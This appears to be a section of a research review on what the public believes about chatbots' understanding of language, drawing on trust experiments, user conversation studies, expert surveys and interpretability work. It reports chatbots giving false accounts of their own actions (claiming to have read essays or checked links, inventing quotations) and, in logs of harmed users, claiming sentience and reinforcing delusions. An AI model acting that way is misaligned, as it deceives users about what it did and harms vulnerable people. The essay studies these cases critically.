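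In a further experiment with 100 people, Shekar and colleagues tested whether the stated source affects trust by labelling answers at random as coming from a doctor, from AI or from a doctor with AI's help. People trusted GPT-3's accurate answers more when they thought a doctor had written them, but the labels otherwise made little difference. Physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them lower than the doctors' answers, while a separate group who didn't know rated the two about equally. The result for physicians is tentative because each group had only a few of them.

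Some people rarely use AI advice. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chatbot once or never, although it was available for nearly every puzzle. They reported trusting AI less and enjoying hard thinking more than the other participants did. They did as well as people without a chatbot, unaffected by its errors or its help.

### Belief in accuracy or belief in understanding

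In most of these experiments, a mistaken belief about accuracy is enough to explain overtrust. Someone can overtrust a bathroom scale that reads three kilos too low without thinking it understands weight. Similarly, many Americans think ChatGPT looks up exact answers in a database, which gives them a strong reason to trust it even if they don't think it has a mind.

A user who thinks a chatbot is accurate will probably also think it has functional understanding, since a system that kept misreading questions could hardly answer a wide range of them correctly. Overtrust is therefore some evidence that people overrate chatbots' functional understanding, though they may be overestimating only how much chatbots know, not how well they interpret questions. It is very weak evidence that people believe in felt understanding, since those who attributed more capacity for experience to ChatGPT relied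 on its advice less.

One kind of overtrust does depend on a belief about understanding. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for her back, and mentions later in her message that she has kidney disease. If it says yes and she trusts the answer because she assumes it took her kidneys into account, she is mistaken about what the chatbot understood. The experiments could hardly detect this, because the researchers chose nearly all the questions in advance and few participants had to explain their own situation. Ordinary users explain theirs all the time, and they can often tell from the reply whether the chatbot understood.

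## Records of conversations and interviews with users

Users reveal some of their ideas about chatbots in ordinary conversations with them, where no researcher has supplied a scale or a list of answers. But they rarely state what they believe. Someone who types "why did you say that?" may think the chatbot had a reason, or may only want a better answer.

### How non-experts find out what a chatbot can do

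For *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, Okada (2024) collected 58 conversations between GPT-3.5 and 45 people in the United States. The participants all used chatbots already, but none worked or studied in computing. They chose what to talk about and which conversations to send in. In conversation analysis, a method from sociology, researchers go through talk turn by turn and interpret each remark partly by the reply it gets.

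In 72 per cent of the conversations, users tried to find out what the system could do or to get a better answer from it. Some asked, "What can you do?" Others asked questions whose answers they already knew. One person asked about traffic on the I-5 motorway, learned that the system had no live data, and then asked for the Spanish for "hello". Okada suggests that this person was going back to an easier request to test whether the system worked at all.

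People who test a chatbot have not simply been taken in by its fluency. None of the 57 people who filled in Okada's questionnaire thought that chatbots' answers were always true. One recommended using very specific wording, as if making a wish to "a malicious genie".

Okada sees signs of anthropomorphism in some of these habits. One user asked "Do you know anything about knitting?" before asking about a knitting technique. People ask each other such questions to spare the other person the embarrassment of refusing, so Okada takes them as a hint that users want to spare the chatbot too. But the question is also practical. Someone unsure what a library catalogue covers will check whether it includes magazines before searching for an article, without attributing feelings to the catalogue.

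The transcripts are better evidence of what users wrongly assumed about the product. Several of these assumptions would be less of a mistake today:

| What some users seemed to assume | Example | Would it be wrong about current chatbots? |
|---|---|---|
| It has live information | Asking for next week's weather in Seattle | Often not, since many search the web |
| It knows where the user is | Asking for restaurants within a mile | It depends on the product and its settings |
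| It remembers earlier conversations | Saying "hello again" and "i am still working on my cover letter" | Often not, since some products keep notes |
| It learns from corrections | Pointing out that a bagel shop it recommended has closed | Usually, though a product may save a note or the company may use the feedback later |

None of these beliefs is about whether chatbots understand language. A supermarket's loyalty scheme records what customers buy, and they can know this without thinking the scheme understands them. The people in Okada's study could have been wrong about all four features and right about what a language model is, or the other way round.

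In 16 per cent of the conversations, users asked about the system's feelings or preferences, or tried to build rapport with it. When one user asked what data it had been trained on, the system replied that it had no access to such details, and the user wrote, "so true bestie I don't know about my brain either". Okada considers several readings of this reply, including a joke, an attempt at friendliness and a clever comment on the comparison between neural networks and brains, and the transcript fits all of them. Another user asked, "Can AI have (even if fake) empathy?", which suggests that the user was not sure it has real empathy.

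Okada also examined 58 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors, many of them enthusiasts and researchers, compare the answers of two models. Only 21 per cent contained any of the same strategies, and none contained anthropomorphism. Okada concludes that non-experts struggle more and anthropomorphize more.

The length of the conversations could explain most of this difference. Okada's conversations averaged 10.4 turns and the Chatbot Arena ones 2.4. If every turn were equally likely to contain one of the strategies, a rate of 72 per cent in the longer conversations would correspond to about 25 per cent in the shorter ones, close to the 21 per cent Okada found. On the same assumption, only about two of the 58 short conversations would have contained anthropomorphism, so finding none is not surprising. This calculation is rough, since people ask some of these questions mostly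 at the start, but it leaves little evidence that experts and non-experts differ in what they believe.

The participants were also not typical of the public. Okada recruited friends, family, colleagues and members of a website where researchers fill in each other's surveys. About two-thirds were women, and about two-thirds were under 35. They had just read a consent form warning about misinformation, and they knew a researcher would read what they sent.

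### When the answer is plainly wrong

*I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025), a master's thesis at Radboud University, draws on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people had with OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. The users shared their conversations in exchange for free access and had no particular study in mind. Erdal searched for exchanges in which a user noticed a factual error and kept pursuing it, found 24, and analysed six closely.

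In one conversation, the user asks for a description of the asteroid Perdix, and the chatbot gives its number as 11195. The user asks whether it isn't 8758, and the chatbot apologises and agrees. The user then asks, "why did you say 11195? did you hallucinate?" The chatbot answers that this was an error and not a hallucination. When the user persists, it adds that it cannot hallucinate because it does not have sensations as humans do. The user objects that hallucination by "ai like you" is widely known, asks where the wrong number came from, and then requests a new overview of "Perdix (8758)", supplying the correct number.

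We can infer that this person knows they are dealing with AI and that such systems make things up. They also learn from the mistake, since they put the right number into the last request. They seem to expect the chatbot to have some access to the causes of its errors, or at least think it worth asking.

We can't tell from a record of a conversation whether the user thinks the chatbot understands language. The user who asks "Why did you say 11195?" may believe the chatbot had a reason, as a person would, but may also want a technical explanation or be curious about what the system will output. The user's refusal to accept the chatbot's explanation doesn't settle the question, because people reject explanations from both colleagues and error messages. Erdal notes that conversation analysis is agnostic about what goes on in people's minds. It can establish that a user treated the chatbot as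 answerable for an error, which is a finding about social behaviour.

Other users treated the chatbot more like a faulty tool. One asked for a paragraph on a Canadian court case about a patient's right to refuse treatment, and the chatbot wrote about a woman sterilised without her consent. The user repeated the name of the case, got the same mistake, and started a new conversation. When that went wrong too, they corrected the chatbot twice, then pasted in 175 words of facts. They never asked for an explanation, but typed "thanks" once they had a usable paragraph. A researcher who counted thank-yous would class this person as sociable, although the user spent most of the exchange working around the chatbot's errors.

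The thesis takes its title from a user who had received three dead links to a laptop manufacturer's website. In one sentence, the user calls the chatbot both "a robot" and "mister". Erdal proposes the word "socioinstrument" for something that people treat both as a malfunctioning tool and as somebody they can complain to. The term describes the behaviour well, but it doesn't show whether the user holds two beliefs, is wavering between them, or is joking.

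Erdal draws on Harold Garfinkel, the sociologist who studied how people made sense of ELIZA, to explain why people hold a machine to account. Garfinkel thought that people start any conversation by assuming that the other party has reasons for what they say and could give them if asked, and that they drop this assumption only when it stops working. He did not think that ELIZA's users were deluded. In one of his experiments, people believed they were asking a therapist yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The answers were random, but many participants said they understood what the therapist had meant.

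The experiment shows how readily people find meaning in replies that nobody meant. But the participants falsely believed that a therapist was answering. The person asking about Perdix knew that the answers came from AI, so if the same habit led them to find meaning in those answers, it did so without that false belief.

Erdal's 24 conversations can't show how common any of this is, because the search picked out users who stayed to argue and missed those who saw an error and closed the window. One of the two search methods looked for repeated apologies from the chatbot, which would favour users who complained.

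### A false account from the chatbot itself

The chatbot apologised to the user with the dead links and suggested that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked the link. Erdal calls this "performative accountability": when users ask a chatbot to account for itself, it produces something that reads like an explanation but does not report what happened. Erdal describes an experiment by Pütz and Esposito in which a chatbot wrongly stated that 9791 is not a prime number. When asked if it was sure, it apologised for having "misspoken" and gave the right answer. When asked again, it went back to the wrong answer.

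Records of conversations and interviews with users matter for the popularity argument because a user's false belief about a chatbot may come from the chatbot's own output. The clearest case is Amanda Guinzburg's conversation with ChatGPT, in which the chatbot's output included the claim that it would read her essays as an editor does.

She had asked ChatGPT how it would know which essays were the strongest. This suggests that she did not take its literary judgement for granted, though she may only have wanted to hear its criteria. She then trusted the answer enough to send the essays. She may have expected ChatGPT to respond to her prose somewhat as an editor would, or only to process the text somehow and produce a useful ranking.

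Stone and Stojnić recount that one user became suspicious because ChatGPT's comments on an essay did not mention Madonna or Instagram. This was a sensible test, since anyone who had read the essay would probably have noticed them. After she caught ChatGPT inventing quotations to support its claim to have read the essay, it said that it could usually read posts on Medium but had trouble with those on Substack. Stone and Stojnić point out that this was also false, because it had not read the Medium essays either.

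Guinzburg was mistaken while she believed that ChatGPT had read her work, but her mistake differs from the ELIZA effect as people usually describe it. ELIZA never claimed to have studied a patient's file, and its users formed their own impression that it understood them. ChatGPT twice answered Guinzburg's direct questions with a false account of having read her work. Similarly, a driver who believes a garage's false claim to have checked the brakes is wrong about the brakes, but the garage is mostly to blame, and it would be odd to conclude that the driver misunderstands how garages work.

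She was also misled about whether ChatGPT had retrieved the essays, which is a narrower matter than whether it understands language. Without the text, it could not have commented on them properly however well it understood English. If she had pasted the text in, whether ChatGPT understood it would still have been an open question. Someone could therefore learn what went wrong in this conversation without changing their opinion of whether chatbots understand language.

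Guinzburg published the exchange as a series of screenshots, and the scientist and critic Gary Marcus publicised it. People who got useful advice on their essays had less reason to publish their exchanges. Her case shows that a careful user can form a false belief in this way, but it can't show how many do.

### What users say about their own relationships with AI

Interviewers can ask users questions that a transcript leaves unanswered. For *Like Having a Really Bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 users of voice assistants such as Siri, and found that people's expectations were very different from what the assistants could do. The title compares a voice assistant to a human personal assistant who is bad at the job, and someone can say this about Siri because it keeps misunderstanding them.

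For *My Chatbot Companion* (2021), Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had formed a friendship with Replika. These users saw it as accepting, understanding and non-judgmental. Next to "accepting", the word "understanding" probably refers to a sympathetic manner more than to a command of English. The interviewees were also chosen because they had made friends with a chatbot, so we would expect them to describe it this way.

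The companion survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center includes comments from many more people. It asked people who use language models socially whether they consider AI a friend, and invited them to explain in their own words. Answering was optional, so nobody can work out percentages from the replies, and the question about friendship will have influenced some of them. But the respondents' wording varies much more than a yes-or-no question would show.

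Some users describe being understood and seem to mean it. One writes that AI "has learned me" and is "completely aware of who I am". Another finds it "very understanding of my life and my situation" and prefers it to a real person. The clearest of these statements describe much more than functional understanding.

Others use similar words but may mean only that the product has stored information about them, which is often true. A respondent who says that AI "knows what I'm up to" explains that they gave it permission to follow them across platforms and devices. Another says it has "a basic understanding of my personality, job, kids and spouse" because it is personalised.

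Several respondents get company or comfort from AI while denying that it has any inner life. One, who is isolated by ill health and relies on AI for their social needs, calls it a technology product that has "no real thoughts or feelings" and tells them what they want to hear. Peters imagined isolated users for whom believing in a conscious listener might be epistemically innocent, but this respondent seems to manage without the belief. Another values "feeling understood" but says AI has no real concern for them and is good at giving the impression of it.

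That last answer distinguishes acting as if one understands from felt understanding, which the Elon survey's earlier "acts like it understands you" question did not. This person would presumably have answered yes to that question, but would deny that AI understands them in the felt sense.

Respondents also give reasons for some of their social behaviour, which experimenters usually have to guess. One thanks Amazon's Alexa+ "because I was raised that way", but ignores its advice to wear a jacket because it doesn't know them the way their wife or friends do. Another is sure that AI has no feelings but still feels bad about insulting it. Nass and Moon's account of politeness as habit fits the first respondent well. But people can be wrong about their own motives, and the students in the Stanford experiments denied being polite at all.

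### Users who came to harm

Some users come to believe firmly that a chatbot has a mind. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to chatbots. Some had answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through a support organisation. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

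The team drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as expressing romantic interest or endorsing a delusion. They had another language model apply the codes to every message, and checked a sample by hand.

All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. One wrote that they were having "a conversation between two sentient beings". On average, the coding model flagged such content in about 21 per cent of a user's messages. The chatbots also claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness. One told its user, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." Such messages made up 21 per cent of the chatbot's messages in the average log and appeared repeatedly in 18 of the 19 logs.

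The figure for chatbots is more reliable than the one for users. In the hand-checked sample, most human raters agreed with the coding model on 13 of the 14 chatbot messages it had flagged for sentience. Most agreed on only 7 of the 12 flagged user messages, and the raters often disagreed with each other. It is hard to tell from a single message whether a user who writes "you're as self-aware as I am" means it or is acting out a story.

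The finding that all 19 users treated a chatbot as sentient at least once is more reliable. Every log had at least five flagged messages. If each flag had a 7 in 12 chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that five were all wrong would be about 1 in 80. But a single message is enough for a user to count. When Moore and colleagues summarised what had gone wrong for each person, AI sentience was a main theme in nine cases. Nine logs, including some of the same ones, featured invented scientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light.

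Users and chatbots seem to have reinforced each other. The chatbot was 2.3 times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience within three messages of a user treating it as a person, and 3.9 times as likely after a user expressed romantic interest. These correlations can't show whether the user or the chatbot started it. One user cited articles and other people's accounts as evidence that the chatbot wasn't sentient, and the chatbot dismissed them. Another began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Mallory's account therefore has to allow that make-believe can turn into belief.

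Belief could also waver in these extreme cases. One participant told the chatbot "you're just an AI" and suggested that it might have lied without knowing. They then decided to stand by the chatbot, because "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

The consequences were serious, and one of the 19 people died by suicide. But these users don't represent chatbot users in general. They joined the study because they had been harmed, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The researchers counted treating the chatbot as sentient as delusional, so the way they chose the sample partly explains why it was common.

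These people also used chatbots far more than most. The longest log contains 121,415 messages from both sides over 583 days, or about 208 a day. Only 8 per cent of American chatbot users say they use one for companionship, and very few of those can be exchanging that many messages. To find out how often ordinary users come to believe that a chatbot is sentient, researchers would need logs from randomly chosen users, including the many who use one briefly for something like a recipe.

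## Whether believing that chatbots understand is a mistake

Believing that chatbots understand language is a mistake only if they do not understand it. People who make the popularity argument assume that chatbots do not, but researchers who study these systems disagree about this, partly because they disagree about what understanding is.

### What researchers believe

The best-known survey of experts predates ChatGPT. In mid-2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. Fifty-one per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Sixty-seven per cent agreed when the model could also learn from images and other data.

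The 51 per cent is a share of the 327 respondents who had recently published at least two papers in the field, minus the few who did not take a side. Mitchell and Krakauer instead give it as a share of all 480 people who completed the survey. Americans agreed far more often than Europeans (61 against 31 per cent). They also made up 58 per cent of respondents, compared with 35 per cent of the members of the field's main professional association. If Americans had made up 35 per cent of respondents and each group's rate of agreement had stayed the same, about 45 per cent would have agreed.

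The question was also about what some model could do in principle, so a researcher could say yes and still think that no existing chatbot understands language. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined. If half of the respondents took the word to mean functional understanding and the other half took it to mean felt understanding, they could have split evenly without disagreeing about what a model can do.

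A newer survey suggests that opinion has changed, though not clearly. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues asked 303 researchers from NLP, neuroscience and other fields which abilities current LLM-based systems lack. Only 36 per cent of the researchers, who were surveyed between November 2024 and January 2025, ticked language understanding, yet about 71 per cent denied that the systems are intelligent. But leaving an ability unticked is weak evidence that a respondent thinks the systems have it, because 47 per cent did not tick "embodiment" either, and hardly any of them can think that ChatGPT has a body. The 36 per cent is better read as the minimum share who deny that chatbots understand language.

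Other expert surveys don't cover whether chatbots understand language. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes one in which 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up existing systems was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. A system could understand every sentence it received and still lack general intelligence.

The researcher Keyon Vafa, quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), said there was "definitely no consensus" on what it would even mean for something to understand. The question was still open enough in October 2026 that *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, gave one section to the sceptical case and another to the replies to it.

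### The octopus argument

The best-known argument that chatbots don't understand language is a story that the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is good at statistics but has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders.

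The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, a reply like "Cool idea" is enough. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it has nothing useful to send.

The reasoning behind the story is as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them.
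2. Nobody can learn a relation from examples of only one side of it.
3. A model trained only on text receives expressions and nothing else.
4. Therefore it cannot learn meaning from its training.

The story's prediction about performance now looks wrong. A current chatbot will give sensible advice about bears and sticks, because its training text contains far more about both than two islanders would send each other. The octopus story is therefore no longer a good argument against functional understanding, but it may still be a good one against semantic understanding, since a system could produce the advice without connecting the word "stick" to any actual stick.

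*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) replies to this. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. Image models represent pictures in much the same way. Researchers can map the text representations onto the image representations accurately enough to find the right visual concept from the text alone. In both kinds of model, "lemon" should be closer to "lime" than to "brick". So text carries a lot of information about how things in the world resemble each other, and the octopus could have worked out that a bear is more like a wolf than like a coconut.

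This weakens the second step of the argument but may not refute it. A street plan without names can match a town perfectly, and someone holding it still won't know which town it shows. In the studies of word and picture representations, the researchers themselves connected the two.

The argument also applies only to models trained on text alone, whereas many current chatbots learn from images and sound as well. That should help with grounding, the link between words and the things they stand for, unless grounding requires a body. The philosopher Cheryl Chen told the Harvard Gazette that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world" in a way that ChatGPT is not. We assume that someone who says "It's raining" has felt rain on their skin. But a person blind from birth can follow most of what other people say about colours, so some semantic understanding seems possible without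 the matching experience, and Chen's requirement fits felt understanding better.

Bender and Koller's other concern is that a model has no intention to communicate. Philosophers disagree about whether its sentences need such an intention behind them to have meaning. Even if they do, the lack of intention is more a problem for speaking than for understanding, because a listener has to recognise what the speaker intends but does not need to intend to say anything in return.

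### Performance and the proofs of 2026

Good performance is the most direct evidence of functional understanding. The main worry is that a system may get the right answers by a trick that fails elsewhere. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a language model called BERT read a short argument and chose which of two statements fitted it. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model had to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT did almost as well as people. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" were clues to many of the answers. When they removed these clues, BERT did no better than chance.

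Shortcuts of this kind can't explain the mathematical results of 2026. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than Erdős had thought possible, using tools from algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics developed for other purposes. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), nine mathematicians verified the argument and rewrote it for human readers. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended accepting it without hesitation if a person had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the most prestigious journal in the field.

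In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it and confirmed that the steps are valid.

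The two results are very strong evidence of functional understanding in mathematics, because no training text contained either proof and a model cannot get past a proof-checker by relying on a superficial cue such as the word "not". They are weaker evidence about everyday language, because a model that can prove theorems about primes may still overlook the kidney disease mentioned in a question about ibuprofen. They also have little bearing on grounding. Having no eyes or hands might make it harder to understand the word "coconut", but it is no handicap in number theory, because nobody can see or touch a prime number.

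Critics reply that proving something is different from understanding it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must give people insight, and they think these proofs have not. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. But De Toffoli and Duede's objection is about what human readers get out of a proof, so it doesn't settle what Claude understood, just as we can't tell what a lecturer understood from the fact that nobody could follow the lecture.

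A better version of the objection starts from what it takes to understand a proof. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people are not satisfied with checking each step and also want to know why the steps come in that order. Gupta and Pruthi add that someone who understands a proof can pick out its key step and summarize the whole. By this standard, a quarter of a million unreadable pages suggest a lack of understanding. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is better evidence of understanding because nine people could work out its main ideas and retell them, although they did the retelling themselves.

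*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) calls AI's general record at explaining proofs "decidedly mixed". This may be partly because models approach mathematics differently from people. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that AI proofs were more likely to differ from human ones when the proofs were more complex. This fits Mitchell and Krakauer's suggestion that such systems may have a nonhuman form of understanding. If so, finding that they don't understand as people do wouldn't show that they don't understand at all.

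### Evidence from inside the models

Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a model instead of its answers. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that the findings of this research make it hard to maintain that LLMs only match surface patterns.

At each layer of the network, a model's activity is a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in this space, called features, correspond to things that a text is about. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, and tested it in three ways:

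- They looked for it in varied inputs. It became active for phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", in several languages, and for pictures of the bridge.
- They checked whether other things set it off. Similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks produced at most weak activity.
- They forced it to ten times its normal maximum. Asked about its physical form, the model then replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

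The first two tests show that the feature correlates with the bridge, and the third shows that the model uses it to produce its output. Models also seem to store facts as connections between features. In a simplified example from Beckmann and Queloz, activity in the bridge feature passes through learned weights that add 0.9 units of "San Francisco", 1.0 of "completed in 1937" and 0.8 of "designed by Joseph Strauss". If the user has asked where the bridge is, the added "San Francisco" activity makes "San Francisco" a likely continuation.

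A smaller experiment gives evidence that a model can keep track of a situation. Researchers trained a language model on sequences of moves in the board game Othello and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity after each move. The model had apparently built a record of the board because this helped it predict the next move.

These findings bear mostly on semantic understanding. A model that associates a nickname, a photograph and a foreign-language sentence with the same bridge has something that functions partly as a concept. The findings are not evidence of felt understanding. Claude 3 Sonnet also had features for emotional expressions, but detecting sadness in a message is different from feeling sad about it.

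Gupta and Pruthi object that an internal model of a situation is not enough for understanding. They use Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When it tests 641, one domino never falls. A system that tracked every domino could report that none of that domino's neighbours fell either, and so on back to the start. But it would miss the real explanation, which is that 641 is prime and the domino falls only if the machine finds a divisor.

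This is a good objection to treating the Othello result as proof of deep understanding, but it sets a high bar for understanding language. A visitor who hears "That domino never falls" understands the sentence without knowing anything about prime numbers. Gupta and Pruthi also claim only that internal models of this kind don't establish that AI understands, not that it cannot.

Models don't always use their best methods, which is a more awkward problem for the case in favour. Beckmann and Queloz accept that the same model may answer one question through a network of connected features and the next through a memorised phrase or a crude rule of thumb. Researchers also dispute how reliably their tools identify the features a model uses. The question "Does Claude understand?" may therefore have no single answer, even in the semantic sense, and a user who sees only the replies can't tell which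 method produced them.

### Mistakes that belittle chatbots

People who deny that chatbots understand can be misinformed too. Of the six misconceptions that Lin sets out, the first three all make LLMs seem simpler than they are:

| Misconception | What is right about it | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs are just autocomplete | They learn by predicting the next token | Further training and tools greatly change what the system can do |
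| They give the average of the internet | They learn the common patterns in their training text | Bland answers usually come from the settings and training that a company chooses |
| They only repeat memorised text | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| They remember everything about a user, or nothing | Their weights do not change during a chat | A product may store information and feed it back in |
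| Safety training is a removable filter | Some products do have separate filters | The training changes the weights that hold the model's knowledge |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill does not show that they have feelings, and having no body does not show that they lack skill |

Lin does not try to settle whether LLMs genuinely understand. The claim that they "understand nothing" counts as a misconception here because it rules out even functional understanding. Someone who says it but means only that ChatGPT has no experiences has not made this mistake.

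Cappelen and Dever collect dismissals of chatbots by journalists and commentators, such as "spicy autocomplete", and object that even if a chatbot is autocomplete, it doesn't follow that it is just autocomplete. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but he isn't therefore just a basketball player. Grindrod gives a more substantial reply, which is that what a model learns can go well beyond the task it learned from. The representations that models learn by predicting words have proved to be the best available for many other tasks that depend on meaning, such as working out whom "he" refers to.

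Cappelen and Dever also argue that a chatbot's blunders do not show that it lacks a mind. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody doubts that they have minds. This is a fair reply about semantic and felt understanding, but blunders do count against functional understanding.

Dismissive ideas also appear in official policy. Lin quotes AI policies of the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, according to which these systems "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". This is hard to reconcile with a disproof that Gowers would have recommended to the *Annals*, unless "human" refers to the experience of thinking rather than its results.

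### Which public beliefs are mistaken

The beliefs that turned up in surveys and interviews differ a good deal in how wrong they are:

| Belief about an LLM chatbot | Is it mistaken? |
|---|---|
| A person types each reply | Yes, on every view of understanding |
| It follows a script of prewritten replies | Yes, on every view |
| It looks up the answer | Partly, since many chatbots search the web but the model still composes the reply |
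| It understands what I type, in the sense that its replies fit | No, for most everyday requests |
| It knows what the words mean | Experts disagree |
| It feels for me when I tell it bad news | Probably, since there is no good evidence for it and most researchers doubt it |

Neither of the two beliefs that are false on every view is a belief that a program understands. They therefore don't support the popularity argument, which depends on users being mistaken in thinking that the program understands.

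Web search makes the belief that chatbots look things up partly true, and it can greatly improve their answers. Lin reports that GPT-4's accuracy on FreshQA, a test of factual questions, rose by between 33 and 49 per cent when it was given search results.

The public and the experts have similar views on whether LLMs have feelings. Højer and colleagues found that 63 per cent of researchers ticked consciousness as something current systems lack, more than ticked any other item. Ordinary Americans in experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Colombatto and colleagues also gave LLMs very low ratings for emotions.

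People may also be right that a chatbot understands but wrong about how much. Some overestimate its understanding, as the experiments on overtrust suggest, and others underestimate it. People who think chatbots follow a script would have no reason to try one on a problem that nobody has written an answer for. Those who told YouGov that AI is worse than humans at complex reasoning may have been thinking of its silly mistakes, which are real, but that judgement is hard to defend for mathematics.

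Even professionals may underuse a model's abilities. Lin describes a 2024 randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. They would have done better on average by following it more often. The trial does not show whether they distrusted its answers or asked it the wrong questions. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed each case independently before the AI combined their assessments. These doctors were 82 to 85 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for those using conventional resources.
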